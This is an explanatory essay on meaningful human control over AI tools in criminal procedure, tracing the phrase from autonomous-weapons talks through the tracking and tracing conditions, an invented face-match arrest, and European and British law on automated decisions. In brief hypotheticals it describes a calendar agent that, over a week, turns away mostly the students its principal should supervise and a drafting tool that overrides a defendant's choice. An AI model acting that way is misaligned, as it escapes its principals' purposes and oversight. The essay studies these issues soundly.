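# Meaningful Human Control over AI Tools in Criminal Procedure

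## Criminal cases, AI tools and the origin of the phrase

People have meaningful human control over a technical system when its outcomes respond to the relevant human reasons and each outcome can be traced to a person who understands the system and can answer for the result. The phrase comes from arguments about weapons. In criminal procedure, it means that police officers, prosecutors and judges who rely on a face match, draft or score from an artificial intelligence (AI) tool should still make the decision themselves and be able to defend it. How hard that is depends on who is deciding, what they are deciding and what the tool gives them, so this section first describes the ordinary course of a criminal case.

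### From suspicion to sentence

Suppose a man robs a petrol station at night and a camera films him. A police officer has to decide whom to suspect, and the standard of evidence at this stage is low. In the United States, an officer may stop someone briefly on "reasonable suspicion", which means specific facts rather than a hunch. To arrest him or search his flat, the police need "probable cause", a fair probability that he committed the crime or that the flat holds evidence. They normally also need a judge's warrant to search the flat. Other countries divide the steps differently, but police everywhere begin with much less than proof. Even at this stage, a suspect can lose his privacy and spend one or more nights in a cell.

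If the evidence withstands scrutiny, a prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect. English prosecutors ask whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution would serve the public interest. German prosecutors must consider a conviction likely. American law requires only probable cause, though many prosecutors' offices set themselves a higher standard. A charge costs the accused money and damages their reputation even if a court later acquits them.

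A judge or magistrate then decides where he waits for his trial. It is an odd decision because so much of it depends on predicting whether he will come to court, pressure the cashier or rob somebody else. Nobody has proved anything yet, but if he is held in custody, he may lose months of his life, as well as his job and his flat.

At trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof in the law. If it succeeds, a judge usually sets the sentence within statutory limits. No single standard of proof governs that choice. The judge weighs the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's record and, in some places, how likely he is to reoffend. The defendant may lose years of freedom or, for the gravest crimes in a few countries, his life. The standard of proof rises as the case proceeds, but the defendant's losses do not rise in step with it. For example,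 a defendant held for eight months before being acquitted loses that time on a standard well below proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Trials differ a good deal between countries. In England and the United States, a jury of lay people decides serious contested cases. The jury gives a verdict of guilty or not guilty without reasons, so most of the checking has to happen before the verdict, when the judge decides which evidence the jurors may hear and instructs them on the law. Most cases never reach a jury. In the United States, well over 90% of convictions come from guilty pleas, often after a bargain with the prosecutor, and in those cases no one tests the evidence at a trial.

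In Germany and Italy, professional judges decide criminal cases, joined by lay members in some of the more serious ones. They weigh the evidence freely, but they must explain in writing why they believed it, and a higher court can overturn a judgment whose reasons are incoherent. Lawyers call this the reasoned evaluation of evidence. The contrast with jury trials matters for AI because a German judge who was convinced by a computer's match must say so in the judgment, whereas if the match convinced twelve jurors, probably nobody will ever find out. The contrast is not absolute, since German courts also approve negotiated judgments and English magistrates decide the great majority of cases without a jury.

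### Where the tools come in

An AI output, meaning whatever the tool gives the person who decides, can enter the robbery case at almost any of these points.

- A face search compares the still from the till camera with a stored collection of faces and returns the closest candidates. Police forces generally treat the result as a lead: information that directs an investigation but that nobody offers as proof of guilt.
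- Data-sorting software goes through seized phones, bank records or the prosecution's own files and ranks or groups what is in them.
- Drafting tools turn a recording, such as the sound from an officer's body camera, into a report or statement for someone to correct and sign.
- Forensic software analyses traces. Probabilistic genotyping, for example, estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to one person.
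- A risk score is a statistical estimate that a person will reoffend or fail to appear in court. It goes to whoever decides on bail, sentence or release.
- Assistants for judges, built on large language models, summarise the record, look up the law and draft text.

Predictive policing tools estimate where crimes will happen and who will commit them. The United Nations' *Human rights in the administration of justice* (2024) warns that these estimates can prompt searches, questioning and arrests.

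It is hard to establish how widely criminal justice systems use AI. The fullest comparison, by Lelieur (2023) in *Artificial Intelligence and Administration of Criminal Justice*, draws on about twenty national reports, most of them written in 2021 or 2022. Most of the countries had only just begun to use AI in this area, and courts in only a few of them used AI risk tools. But the national experts often could not get clear answers, because some authorities declined to describe their methods and others denied using AI. The Chilean police denied using it, although researchers described one of their systems as partly machine learning. The reports also predate the widespread use of language models. In March 2026, Wroblewski, in *AI in Criminal Justice*, described AI as becoming a routine part of the system, with police using it to draft reports and prosecutors using it to manage the evidence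 they must share and to support charging decisions.

Judges have also been trying AI tools. The United Nations report mentions one who consulted a generative model about the law on bail in an assault case. It also mentions "smart courts" in one country that were piloting programmes to help make decisions, under close human supervision.

Formally, a person decides in each of these uses. The officer makes the arrest and the judge signs the judgment. The concern is that the person may add nothing except the signature. Diplomats had faced the same concern some years earlier in a very different setting.

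### A phrase from the weapons talks

In November 2013, delegates met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, were a new subject for them. Article 36, a small British organisation named after a treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, had prepared a memo. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) granted that no state was likely to defend a machine that roamed at will and killed people with no human control. The harder case was an operator who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. There is a human in the loop, since a person must act before the weapon does, but that person controls nothing that matters. Article 36 therefore asked the delegates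 what constitutes "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

The memo's worked example was a weapon that armies already had, the sensor-fused munition. A commander fires it over a chosen area, its sensors look for a pattern such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that fits, which might be a tractor or a school bus. Any control the commander has comes from limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time, so that the commander can know what else with a warm engine could be there. A face search is similar in some ways. It also looks for a measurable pattern that stands in for what the user wants to find, and the quality of the result depends heavily on which other faces are in the pool.

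UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control", though people were already using the term "human control". According to the paper, the new phrase appealed because it let diplomats start with people and ask what a commander must know and do before anyone can hold that commander responsible. Much of the earlier debate had been about what future machines might be able to do and where automation ends and autonomy begins, which diplomats could argue about indefinitely.

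Article 36 (2016) took this to its conclusion and proposed defining the weapons themselves as systems with elements of autonomy that lack the necessary human control. The organisation based its proposal on the view that machines run a process rather than apply legal rules, and that a human commander must judge in advance whether that process will keep the attack lawful. Humanitarian law requires that judgment for each attack. If armies expand the notion of "an attack" to cover wider areas and longer periods, each human judgment will cover more violence and become less meaningful. A fairly direct parallel in criminal justice would be a police force that approves a tool once and then uses its outputs in thousands of cases.

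Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 largely agreed, but replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states spelled out what control requires. It listed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the tool and the setting; timely human judgment with a chance to intervene; and a framework of accountability. UNIDIR added that treaties already use undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". It also recorded the analyst Paul Scharre's objection that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards.

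The defence works for a slogan meant to get negotiators talking, but it is less help to a judge who needs to know now whether she is in control of a risk score. Philosophers of technology later defined the phrase more precisely, in terms of reasons and of people who can answer for outcomes. In November 2026 the states in the talks agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

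### Into the courtroom

In 2020, before there was a treaty on autonomous weapons, the Italian scholar Giulio Ubertis put the phrase in the title of an article on criminal justice, *Intelligenza artificiale, giustizia penale, controllo umano significativo*. He later applied it to expert evidence in *Perizia, prova scientifica e intelligenza artificiale nel processo penale*. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), who had also written for the weapons talks, made the most explicit transfer. In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, they set out to learn from weapons and surgical robots what courts should require of AI.

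Amoroso and Tamburrini found the same kinds of arguments in the debates over autonomous weapons and judicial AI. Defenders of autonomous weapons promise fewer casualties, and defenders of judicial AI promise impartial and uniform decisions. Opponents in both debates reply that a human should make decisions that affect a person's basic rights. Both technologies could also cause harms that a count of immediate results leaves out. Autonomous weapons could start a new arms race. In the courts, Amoroso and Tamburrini feared that the law would stagnate, because a system trained on past judgments would keep applying old rules uniformly after society's views had changed.

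The weapons debate already had a scale of five levels of control, from a human who picks the target to a machine that attacks on its own. Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed four levels for courts. At the first, a human does the judicial work with a program's support. At the second, the program recommends a decision and the human approves it or departs from it, giving reasons for any departure. At the third, the program issues a binding decision, which a human checks only if a party asks. At the fourth, the program's decision is final. Amoroso and Tamburrini allowed decisions about personal freedom only at the first level, or at most the second, arguing that human control must catch errors, establish who is responsible and keep a moral agent as the source of the decision.

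Two details of this scheme suit criminal cases poorly. It was written for courts in general, and it treats rulings on the admissibility of evidence as an example of routine work fit for lower levels of control. In a jury trial, such a ruling may be the most important one the judge makes. At the second level, the judge must give reasons for disagreeing with the program but apparently not for agreeing with it, which makes agreement easier for a busy court.

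The comparison between a weapon and a verdict holds only in part. The original phrase rests on two ideas. The first, that no machine should use force without any human control, has little relevance in a criminal court today, because a person still signs the warrant, the charge and the judgment. The second, that a person who merely presses a fire button when a computer prompts it is not exercising meaningful control, applies almost unchanged, because a magistrate who always signs in line with the score is in much the same position as that operator.

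A missile strike cannot be appealed, but a criminal defendant has a lawyer, a hearing and usually a higher court. The defendant therefore has some chance of contestation, the ability to examine and challenge an AI output and how the tool produced it. A court also has days or months to decide, while an air-defence crew has seconds. These advantages are a reason to expect more of human control in court than on a battlefield, although they help less when a defendant pleads guilty before anyone has examined the AI output.

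A verdict also publicly condemns a person for doing wrong, which an attack does not. *Justice by Algorithm*, a paper on sentencing, treats this condemnation as valuable in itself and argues that algorithms threaten it even when they only advise. Under a principle it calls "meaningful public control", the paper would keep strict limits on algorithms even if they became as good as human judges. This argument will not persuade someone who cares only about accurate sentences, but it gives a reason for human control that better software would not remove and that has no obvious counterpart in the law of targeting.

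The last difference is that the relevant information is split among several people. Article 36 wanted a human to have enough information about the aim, the technology and the setting to make an informed judgment. In the robbery case, no one person may ever have all of it. The officer knows how blurred the still was, the vendor knows how often the software errs, and the prosecutor knows what other evidence there is, while the judge may see one line in a file. In 2014, UNIDIR asked whether meaningful control is equally necessary at every stage of a military operation, from gathering intelligence to the decision to attack. That question is harder to answer for criminal procedure, because different people are responsible for its stages and apply different standards of proof.

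## Control as responsiveness to reasons: tracking and tracing

The delegates in Geneva used the phrase "meaningful human control" without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and most later philosophical work on the subject starts from their definition. Their examples are mostly weapons and self-driving cars, but they thought human control worth protecting wherever basic rights such as life, bodily safety, freedom or privacy are at stake, and this clearly includes arrests.

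### Guidance control

The account comes out of the debate about free will. Compatibilists think a person can be responsible for an act even if causes such as genes, upbringing and circumstance fully explain it, as long as the person had the right kind of control. Some other philosophers hold that people are responsible only if their decisions somehow escape such causes. Compatibilism is convenient for writing about machines. If responsibility does not rest on a power that only humans have, then handing part of a decision to a device does not automatically destroy responsibility, and one can ask which ways of handing it over do.

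In a 1998 book, the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called the right kind of control "guidance control". It requires that the mechanism behind an act, meaning the process that led to it, respond to reasons. Across a fair range of situations, though perhaps not every time, the person would notice a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a neighbour collapse in the street, know that she ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. Her fear would keep her indoors however strong the reasons for going out, so she lacks guidance control.

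The mechanism also has to be the agent's own, which rules out brainwashing and manipulation. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This means they believe, on proper evidence, that their choices have effects and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. A person who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense, because she knows that the coin is random and cannot blame it afterwards.

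### Two conditions for a system

When an officer makes an arrest after a face search, the process behind the arrest includes her brain, the software, the stored photographs, the case file and the rules she works under. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore apply Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements to the whole system of people and machines.

The requirement of responding to reasons becomes the tracking condition. The system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts. "Respond" has a precise sense here, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge: had the reasons or the facts been different, the outcome would have been different too. Suppose a viewer sees Federer win match point in a televised final and concludes that he is this year's champion. In fact rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's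 final, which Federer also won. Play then resumes and he wins again. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he did not know it, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. For a face search, the test comes to this:

- If this man were the robber, the search would point to him.
- If he were not the robber, it would not.

A tool can do well in trials and still fail the second part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to make no mistakes. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. They do not demand perfection, and they accept tools that work with probabilities. Somebody has to decide how reliable a tool must be for each purpose.

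The ownership requirement becomes the tracing condition. Lawyers and philosophers already trace responsibility back through time. A drunk driver may be unable to brake when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew that she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also trace responsibility across people. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them to account for those effects.

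Both conditions are necessary, but meeting both does not guarantee a good result, because people can fully control a system and still use it for something wicked.

On this account, the operator at the fire button lacks control because he would press it no matter who was in the target area. A designer working several years earlier may have more control. If she knows that blurred pictures produce false matches and builds the software to reject them, her judgment will reduce the number of innocent people who come under suspicion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven even accept in principle that a weapon could remain under control with nobody supervising the attack, provided that commanders had planned its use properly. They doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a rule requiring commanders to understand a weapon does not ensure that they do.

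They also count the institution as part of the system because of that doubt. Training, forms and the division of duties determine whether a fact reaches anyone who will act on it. Changing the surroundings can be as effective as changing the machine. For example, if a self-driving car cannot cope with cyclists, planners can give it a separate lane.

### An arrest on a face match

The petrol station robbery can serve again as an example, with some invented details. Officer Brandt runs the blurred still through her force's face search, and the top match is a man named Keller, with a low similarity score beside his name. That afternoon, a colleague telephones Keller's employer and notes in the file that Keller was on the night shift at a bakery forty kilometres away. Brandt looks at the name and photograph but reads neither the score nor the note. She drives to Keller's flat and arrests him.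 She has taken the training course, is in no hurry and could open the note with one click. The tool lowers its scores for poor images.

Tracking fails because Brandt wants to catch only the robber, but she would have arrested Keller whether or not he had an alibi and however weak the match was. Tracking would fail even if the employer had lied and Keller was the robber. She would then have caught the right man by luck, just as the television viewer was right about Federer by luck.

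The tracing condition is met, because Brandt knew that a match is only a lead and that people would blame her for a careless arrest. The arrest was still not under meaningful human control, because the tracking condition was not met, but Brandt is answerable for it.

Now suppose that she never had the training and believes that the software identifies people. Tracking still fails, and so does tracing to Brandt. Tracing to the developers or the chief of police fails too, because one person must meet both halves of the condition. The developers know how often the tool errs but assume that the police check every result. The chief knows that he answers for arrests but thinks that the tool is almost never wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and they conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap, in which a harm occurs but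 no one can fairly be held responsible for it. If the chief had read the error rates and cancelled the training to save money, tracing would lead to him.

In another version of the case, Brandt has her training but too little time, because the force now requires officers to act on a match within ten minutes and the file is long. Tracking fails as before, but this time Brandt can do little about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot locked into a cockpit system that prevents him from avoiding a collision. He may be responsible if he could have checked the system before take-off and did not. If he did all he could, responsibility passes to the people who designed or maintained the system. By the same reasoning, whoever wrote the ten-minute rule is responsible in Brandt's case, if that person understood what it would do. Brandt may share some of the responsibility if she had worked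 under the rule for a year and never objected.

In another version, the note sits in a different unit's database, which Brandt cannot open. The force had the alibi but Brandt did not, so tracking fails at the level of the institution. Whoever designed the access rules must answer for that part of the failure, though Brandt still has to explain why she ignored the score. The case would be different if nobody had yet spoken to the employer and the match had been strong. Keller would still be innocent, but the police may arrest on much less than proof, so a mistaken arrest can still be a proper response to the available evidence and does not by itself show that control was missing.

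Finally, suppose the tool ignores image quality, so that a blurred image can receive as high a score as a passport photograph. Had Brandt read the score, it would have misled her. Tracking now fails inside the software as well, and Brandt could not correct that by being more careful. Tracing depends on whether anyone had tested the tool on poor images. If the vendor had done so and not disclosed the results, its staff are responsible for the false score. If nobody had, there is a responsibility gap for the false score, although Brandt remains responsible for ignoring the alibi.

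The force could also fix the original case without improving Brandt. It could lock the arrest form until she entered the score and any alibi on file, and require a sergeant to approve the arrest. The arrest would then depend on the right facts, as long as the sergeant read the form.

### Whose reasons?

In all these versions Brandt wanted the right man. If she instead wanted the case closed and did not care who went to prison, a tool that always supplied a plausible name would serve her reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a military version of this result. They hold that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control, because the weapon does what she wants, and that she is guilty for that reason. Under their definition, the reasons need only be human and relevant, and they may belong to a designer or a legislator as well as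 to the user. Whether a tool is under meaningful human control therefore depends almost entirely on which reasons count as relevant.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arranged reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are narrow and close to the act, such as the intention to pick Keller up this afternoon. Distal reasons are broader and further from it, such as the aim of catching the robber or the legal norm against arrests without grounds. The two suggested, as a simple rule, that a system should respond to a proximal reason only when it does not conflict with a more distal one. Brandt's arrest of Keller carried out the intention to pick him up, but it did not catch the robber and it violated the norm against arrests without grounds.

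A scale of this kind still mixes what people want with what they ought to do. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that tracking should concern only normative reasons, which really count for or against an act, and not motivating reasons, which moved the person to act. Keller's alibi was a strong normative reason not to arrest him, but Brandt did not have it in mind. If tracking meant following her motives, the arrest would satisfy the tracking condition.

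Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that ignoring people's actual motives can be wrong too. For example, it may be wrong for a self-driving car to refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino. The objection has less force in criminal procedure, because an officer's private wishes have no standing against the law, but it still has some. A defendant may refuse to use a true alibi because it would expose an affair, and a defence lawyer's drafting tool that overrode his decision would serve him poorly.

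Veluwenkamp also raised a deeper worry, that on many moral theories a good reason is a reason for everybody. If Keller's alibi is equally a reason for Brandt, the vendor and the chief of police, a system's response to it does not show which of them is in control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that people hold reasons through their roles. Confidentiality binds a researcher as a member of her institution, and the duty to mentor binds her as a supervisor, so a system that tracks those reasons tracks hers. They concede that this limits the account to cases where somebody has such a role.

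Criminal procedure has many roles, and the law specifies what each requires. Even so, Veluwenkamp's own preferred solution is simpler and probably sufficient. Under it, tracking requires only that the system respond to the right reasons, and tracing determines who is responsible. The alibi should have stopped the arrest no matter whose reason it was, and Brandt is responsible for the arrest because checking was her job.

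### When the reasons conflict

Even when people agree on which reasons count, those reasons can conflict. After the robbery, the police have reason to hurry, because the robber may strike again. The defence has reason to want the alibi checked and the tool's records opened, and the court has reason to want reliable evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect such disagreements. Two people can accept the tracking condition and still dispute whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about what the system should respond to.

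Kozlovski thinks the trouble goes further, because reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice. His main example, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary on one side usually would not decide the matter. Kozlovski adds the example of an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages and who must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could give each consideration a number and calculate the best response, but the numbers would be invented. Kozlovski makes the same complaint about the scale of proximal and distal reasons, which seems to need a common measure that may not exist.

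In criminal cases, the law has settled many of these conflicts in advance. The presumption of innocence and the standards of proof determine how a court should decide when the evidence is uncertain, and a tool can follow them. But the law also leaves a good deal to discretion, and Kozlovski's point applies there. For example, a judge may have to weigh a defendant's liberty against the safety of others. A system that merges the two into one recommendation already contains a trade-off, probably one made far from the court. Kozlovski imagines a doctor whose system recommends one transplant patient over another. She cannot justify the choice by citing the patient's age if other considerations were equally good reasons to choose the second patient. She needs to know what trade-offs the designers built in.

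Kozlovski mentions several solutions but endorses none. Designers can pick one precise standard more or less arbitrarily, a person can commit to one option and make it her own, or the tool can withhold a recommendation when the reasons don't settle the choice. The first seems worst for a judge who must give reasons, because she would be defending someone else's arbitrary choice.

### Can a scapegoat satisfy tracing?

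Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame after an accident. They would not accept a police force's attempt to meet the condition by writing in its manual, "The arresting officer is responsible for every match." Kozlovski similarly says that arbitrarily naming the safety driver or an engineer as responsible for the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car would not have achieved tracing, because the person named needs the training and the practical means to act.

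The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". AIhub explains that the person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of a crash. It adds that people in this position also quietly correct most of the errors, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. For example, an officer who discards nine bad matches makes the tool look reliable, but she takes the blame if she misses a tenth.

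Good records do not solve the problem either. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct from logs how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for the consequences. A log could show that Brandt opened the search at 14:02 and left for Keller's flat at 14:05, but not that she understood what she was looking at.

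A weakness of the original condition is that it asks for only "at least one" suitable person, who need only be "in the position to understand". One well-informed official at headquarters could arguably satisfy it for tens of thousands of arrests that she never sees. The condition excludes an uninformed scapegoat but does little to exclude a distant expert who plays no active part.

Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility: being a proper target of blame, being able to explain and justify the decision, and having made a decision that expresses one's own values. His example is a hiring manager who rejects an applicant by following an accredited program with a hidden bias. The manager had no way of knowing about the bias, cannot explain the rejection and does not share the prejudice, so he is not responsible in any of the three senses. An officer who carefully followed a certified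 but defective face search would be in much the same position. Philosophers disagree about whether real cases ever leave nobody responsible, but Kozlovski notes that the account does not depend on the answer.

Baum and colleagues propose to close the gap by separating answering for a harm from being blamed for it. They hold that a person whose role includes guarding against a type of harm must answer for it, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the particular case. They reply to the objection that nobody can respond to a reason unavailable at the time by arguing that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. If her precautions were reasonable, she can say so, and the matter ends without blame.

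This suits a police force fairly well. The chief who approved the face search would owe Keller an explanation in every version of the case, and requiring him to give one would not make him a scapegoat. Keller may reasonably feel that an explanation does little to make up for a night in a cell, but Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.

### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to relevant moral reasons" directly from the definition. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore used the tracking and tracing conditions to derive four properties that a team could work on. Their own team included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers. They tried out the properties on paper with automated vehicles and a program that scores job interviews.

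- **A moral operating domain.** Engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system ought to operate. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but it should not be. A police force might allow face searches only for serious crimes and reasonably sharp images.
- **Compatible representations.** People and software need compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. In the hiring example they need to mean the same thing by "competence". In the arrest, Brandt takes "match" to mean "this is the man", while the software has only found the closest face in its collection.
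- **Ability and authority that fit responsibility.** Nobody should carry more responsibility than they have authority, or more authority than they have ability. A manager who simply signs off the program's hiring recommendations has the authority to decide but is not exercising the ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state that people must not serve as scapegoats.
- **Explicit links to aware people.** Whoever makes a morally significant decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, others should be able to get from any outcome back to the human decisions behind it.

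The last property requires more than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, and it addresses part of the problem of the distant official. She would have to be aware of her responsibility when making decisions, and somebody would have to record those decisions. The third property is the most useful for criminal justice because it lets a defence lawyer ask whether the officer could have judged the match and whether she was free to reject it.

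The list came from discussion rather than from a study of systems that had succeeded or failed. Its weakest part is the moral domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that its boundaries will remain blurred because people disagree about morality, so checking whether a system has stayed inside them takes judgment.

### Refinements since 2025

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, argues that attempts to apply the concept increasingly diverge. He proposes general principles and a framework that covers everyone with influence over a system, from the operator to the regulator. He notes that one military framework considers only the operator. His review covers defence, driving and healthcare, so the framework remains untested in court.

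Others have begun to measure control. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests tracking in AI models for driving by changing the human reasons given to a model and checking whether its decisions change sensibly, without needing access to the model's inner workings. A police force could do something similar by submitting the same face at ten levels of blur and checking how the score changes, though this would test only the software and not the officer. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares how drivers behave with how much control they feel they have. The same comparison would be useful for officers and judges, who may feel more in control than they are.

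Unlike self-driving cars, most AI tools in criminal justice provide information rather than act. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the tracking and tracing conditions to tools that produce knowledge. Tracing then requires that someone can understand the tool's behaviour by the standards of the relevant discipline. For a face match, those would be the standards of forensic comparison, which few arresting officers have learned.

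Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, attacks the tracking condition with the example of a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. The thermostat did not respond to the owner's moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood argues that the owner still controlled it and simply forgot his duty.

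Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the owner is part of the system, and that the system as a whole failed to respond. In Brandt's case, the dispute is partly about words. Wood would presumably say that she had control and used it badly, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that control was missing, and both sides hold her responsible. But Wood's description suggests disciplining Brandt, while theirs also gives the force a reason to examine its forms, training and deadlines, which makes it more likely to prevent another bad arrest.

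Wood's positive proposal fits the original account better than the thermostat does. Under it, people can control a system they cannot supervise if they set strict limits on its use beforehand, so that it extends their will. The danger is that they offload their will onto the system instead. A detective who has decided whom to look for and why, and who uses a face search to find candidates, is extending their will, while one who arrests whoever the search ranks first is offloading it.

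Baum and colleagues develop a similar idea for AI agents, which carry out long series of small steps that nobody could approve one by one. The person in charge writes down the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it must respect and the points at which it must call a human. Afterwards she inspects the results and revises the instructions. In their example, an agent managing a professor's calendar has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision. An agent that sorts a case file could go wrong in the same way, leaving out one kind of document entirely even though each of its choices was defensible.

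Their account assumes that a single person is in charge of the system, and they say it needs further work to cover cases where several people share oversight. In Keller's case, the vendor, the chief, Brandt and her colleague each controlled part of what happened, and a prosecutor and a judge may later do so too.

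## How it differs from human oversight and a human in the loop

Lawmakers have mostly written requirements other than meaningful human control into statute. They restrict decisions made by machine alone, let people request human review, or require designers to build systems that people can oversee. These requirements don't ensure meaningful human control, though they are easily confused with it because each puts a person somewhere near the AI output. Officer Brandt's force could have complied with most of them even though she arrested Keller without opening the note about his alibi.

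### A human in the loop

A human is in the loop if a person must act before an AI output takes effect, however well or badly they do it. Brandt's arrest of Keller meets this definition because the software could not make the arrest itself. If the force added a clerk who had to click "confirm" before any match went to a patrol car, there would be two humans in the loop. But if she confirmed four hundred matches a shift and saw only two photographs each time, she would not see Keller's alibi, so it would be no more likely to stop the arrest.

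According to *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law*, a criterion for stricter regulation in one draft of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, was that a system's output took effect immediately, without human validation. The next draft dropped this criterion, partly because adding a human intermediary would have been an easy way to avoid the stricter rules.

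### Decisions by machine alone

European data protection law restricts decisions in which no human takes part. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR does not cover the police or prosecutors when they process personal data to fight crime. That processing falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, and Article 11 of the directive obliges member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them.

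The exceptions in Article 22 let a company automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents or if the law authorises it. Article 11 allows only legal authorisation, which makes sense because a suspect in custody can hardly consent freely. The authorising law must provide safeguards, but Article 11 names only the right to obtain human intervention. Article 22 also mentions the right to put one's case and to contest the decision.

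If "solely" is read literally, one signature takes a decision outside the ban. Brandt would satisfy that reading, and so would a magistrate who spends ten seconds on each file and always signs in line with the score.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

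The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When a third party "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies.

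The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would owe OQ an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA, which did know, would owe her nothing. Keller's case had much the same split between the developers and the chief of police. The judgment puts the duty to explain on the party that knows how the score was reached. This is a step towards the tracing condition, but requiring a company to disclose its method still falls some way short of having a person who can answer for the result.

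The same reasoning could apply to risk scores in criminal courts. If the magistrates in a district detain nearly everyone who scores above seven, the score is arguably the decision, and Article 11 would prohibit it unless a statute authorised it and provided safeguards. This is an inference, because the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR, and the wording of Article 11 is similar but not identical.

It would also be hard to prove. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. The CJEU set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement doesn't show how magistrates reached their decisions. Magistrates who follow a score in 95 cases out of 100 may be approving whatever the tool recommends, or they may have read every file and found that the tool was usually right. Under the tracking condition,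 the difference depends on whether they would have released a defendant with a high score if the file had shown that he missed his last hearing because he was in hospital.

Brandt's case raises the opposite problem. Her colleagues may discard most of their matches, so the force as a whole does not draw strongly on the tool, but she relied on it completely that afternoon. A test based on the force's general pattern of use would miss her arrest, whereas the tracking condition applies to each case.

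### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

In 2025 the British Parliament replaced the rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018* on automated decisions by law enforcement bodies, and the new rules take the quality of human involvement into account. Under the new section 50A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

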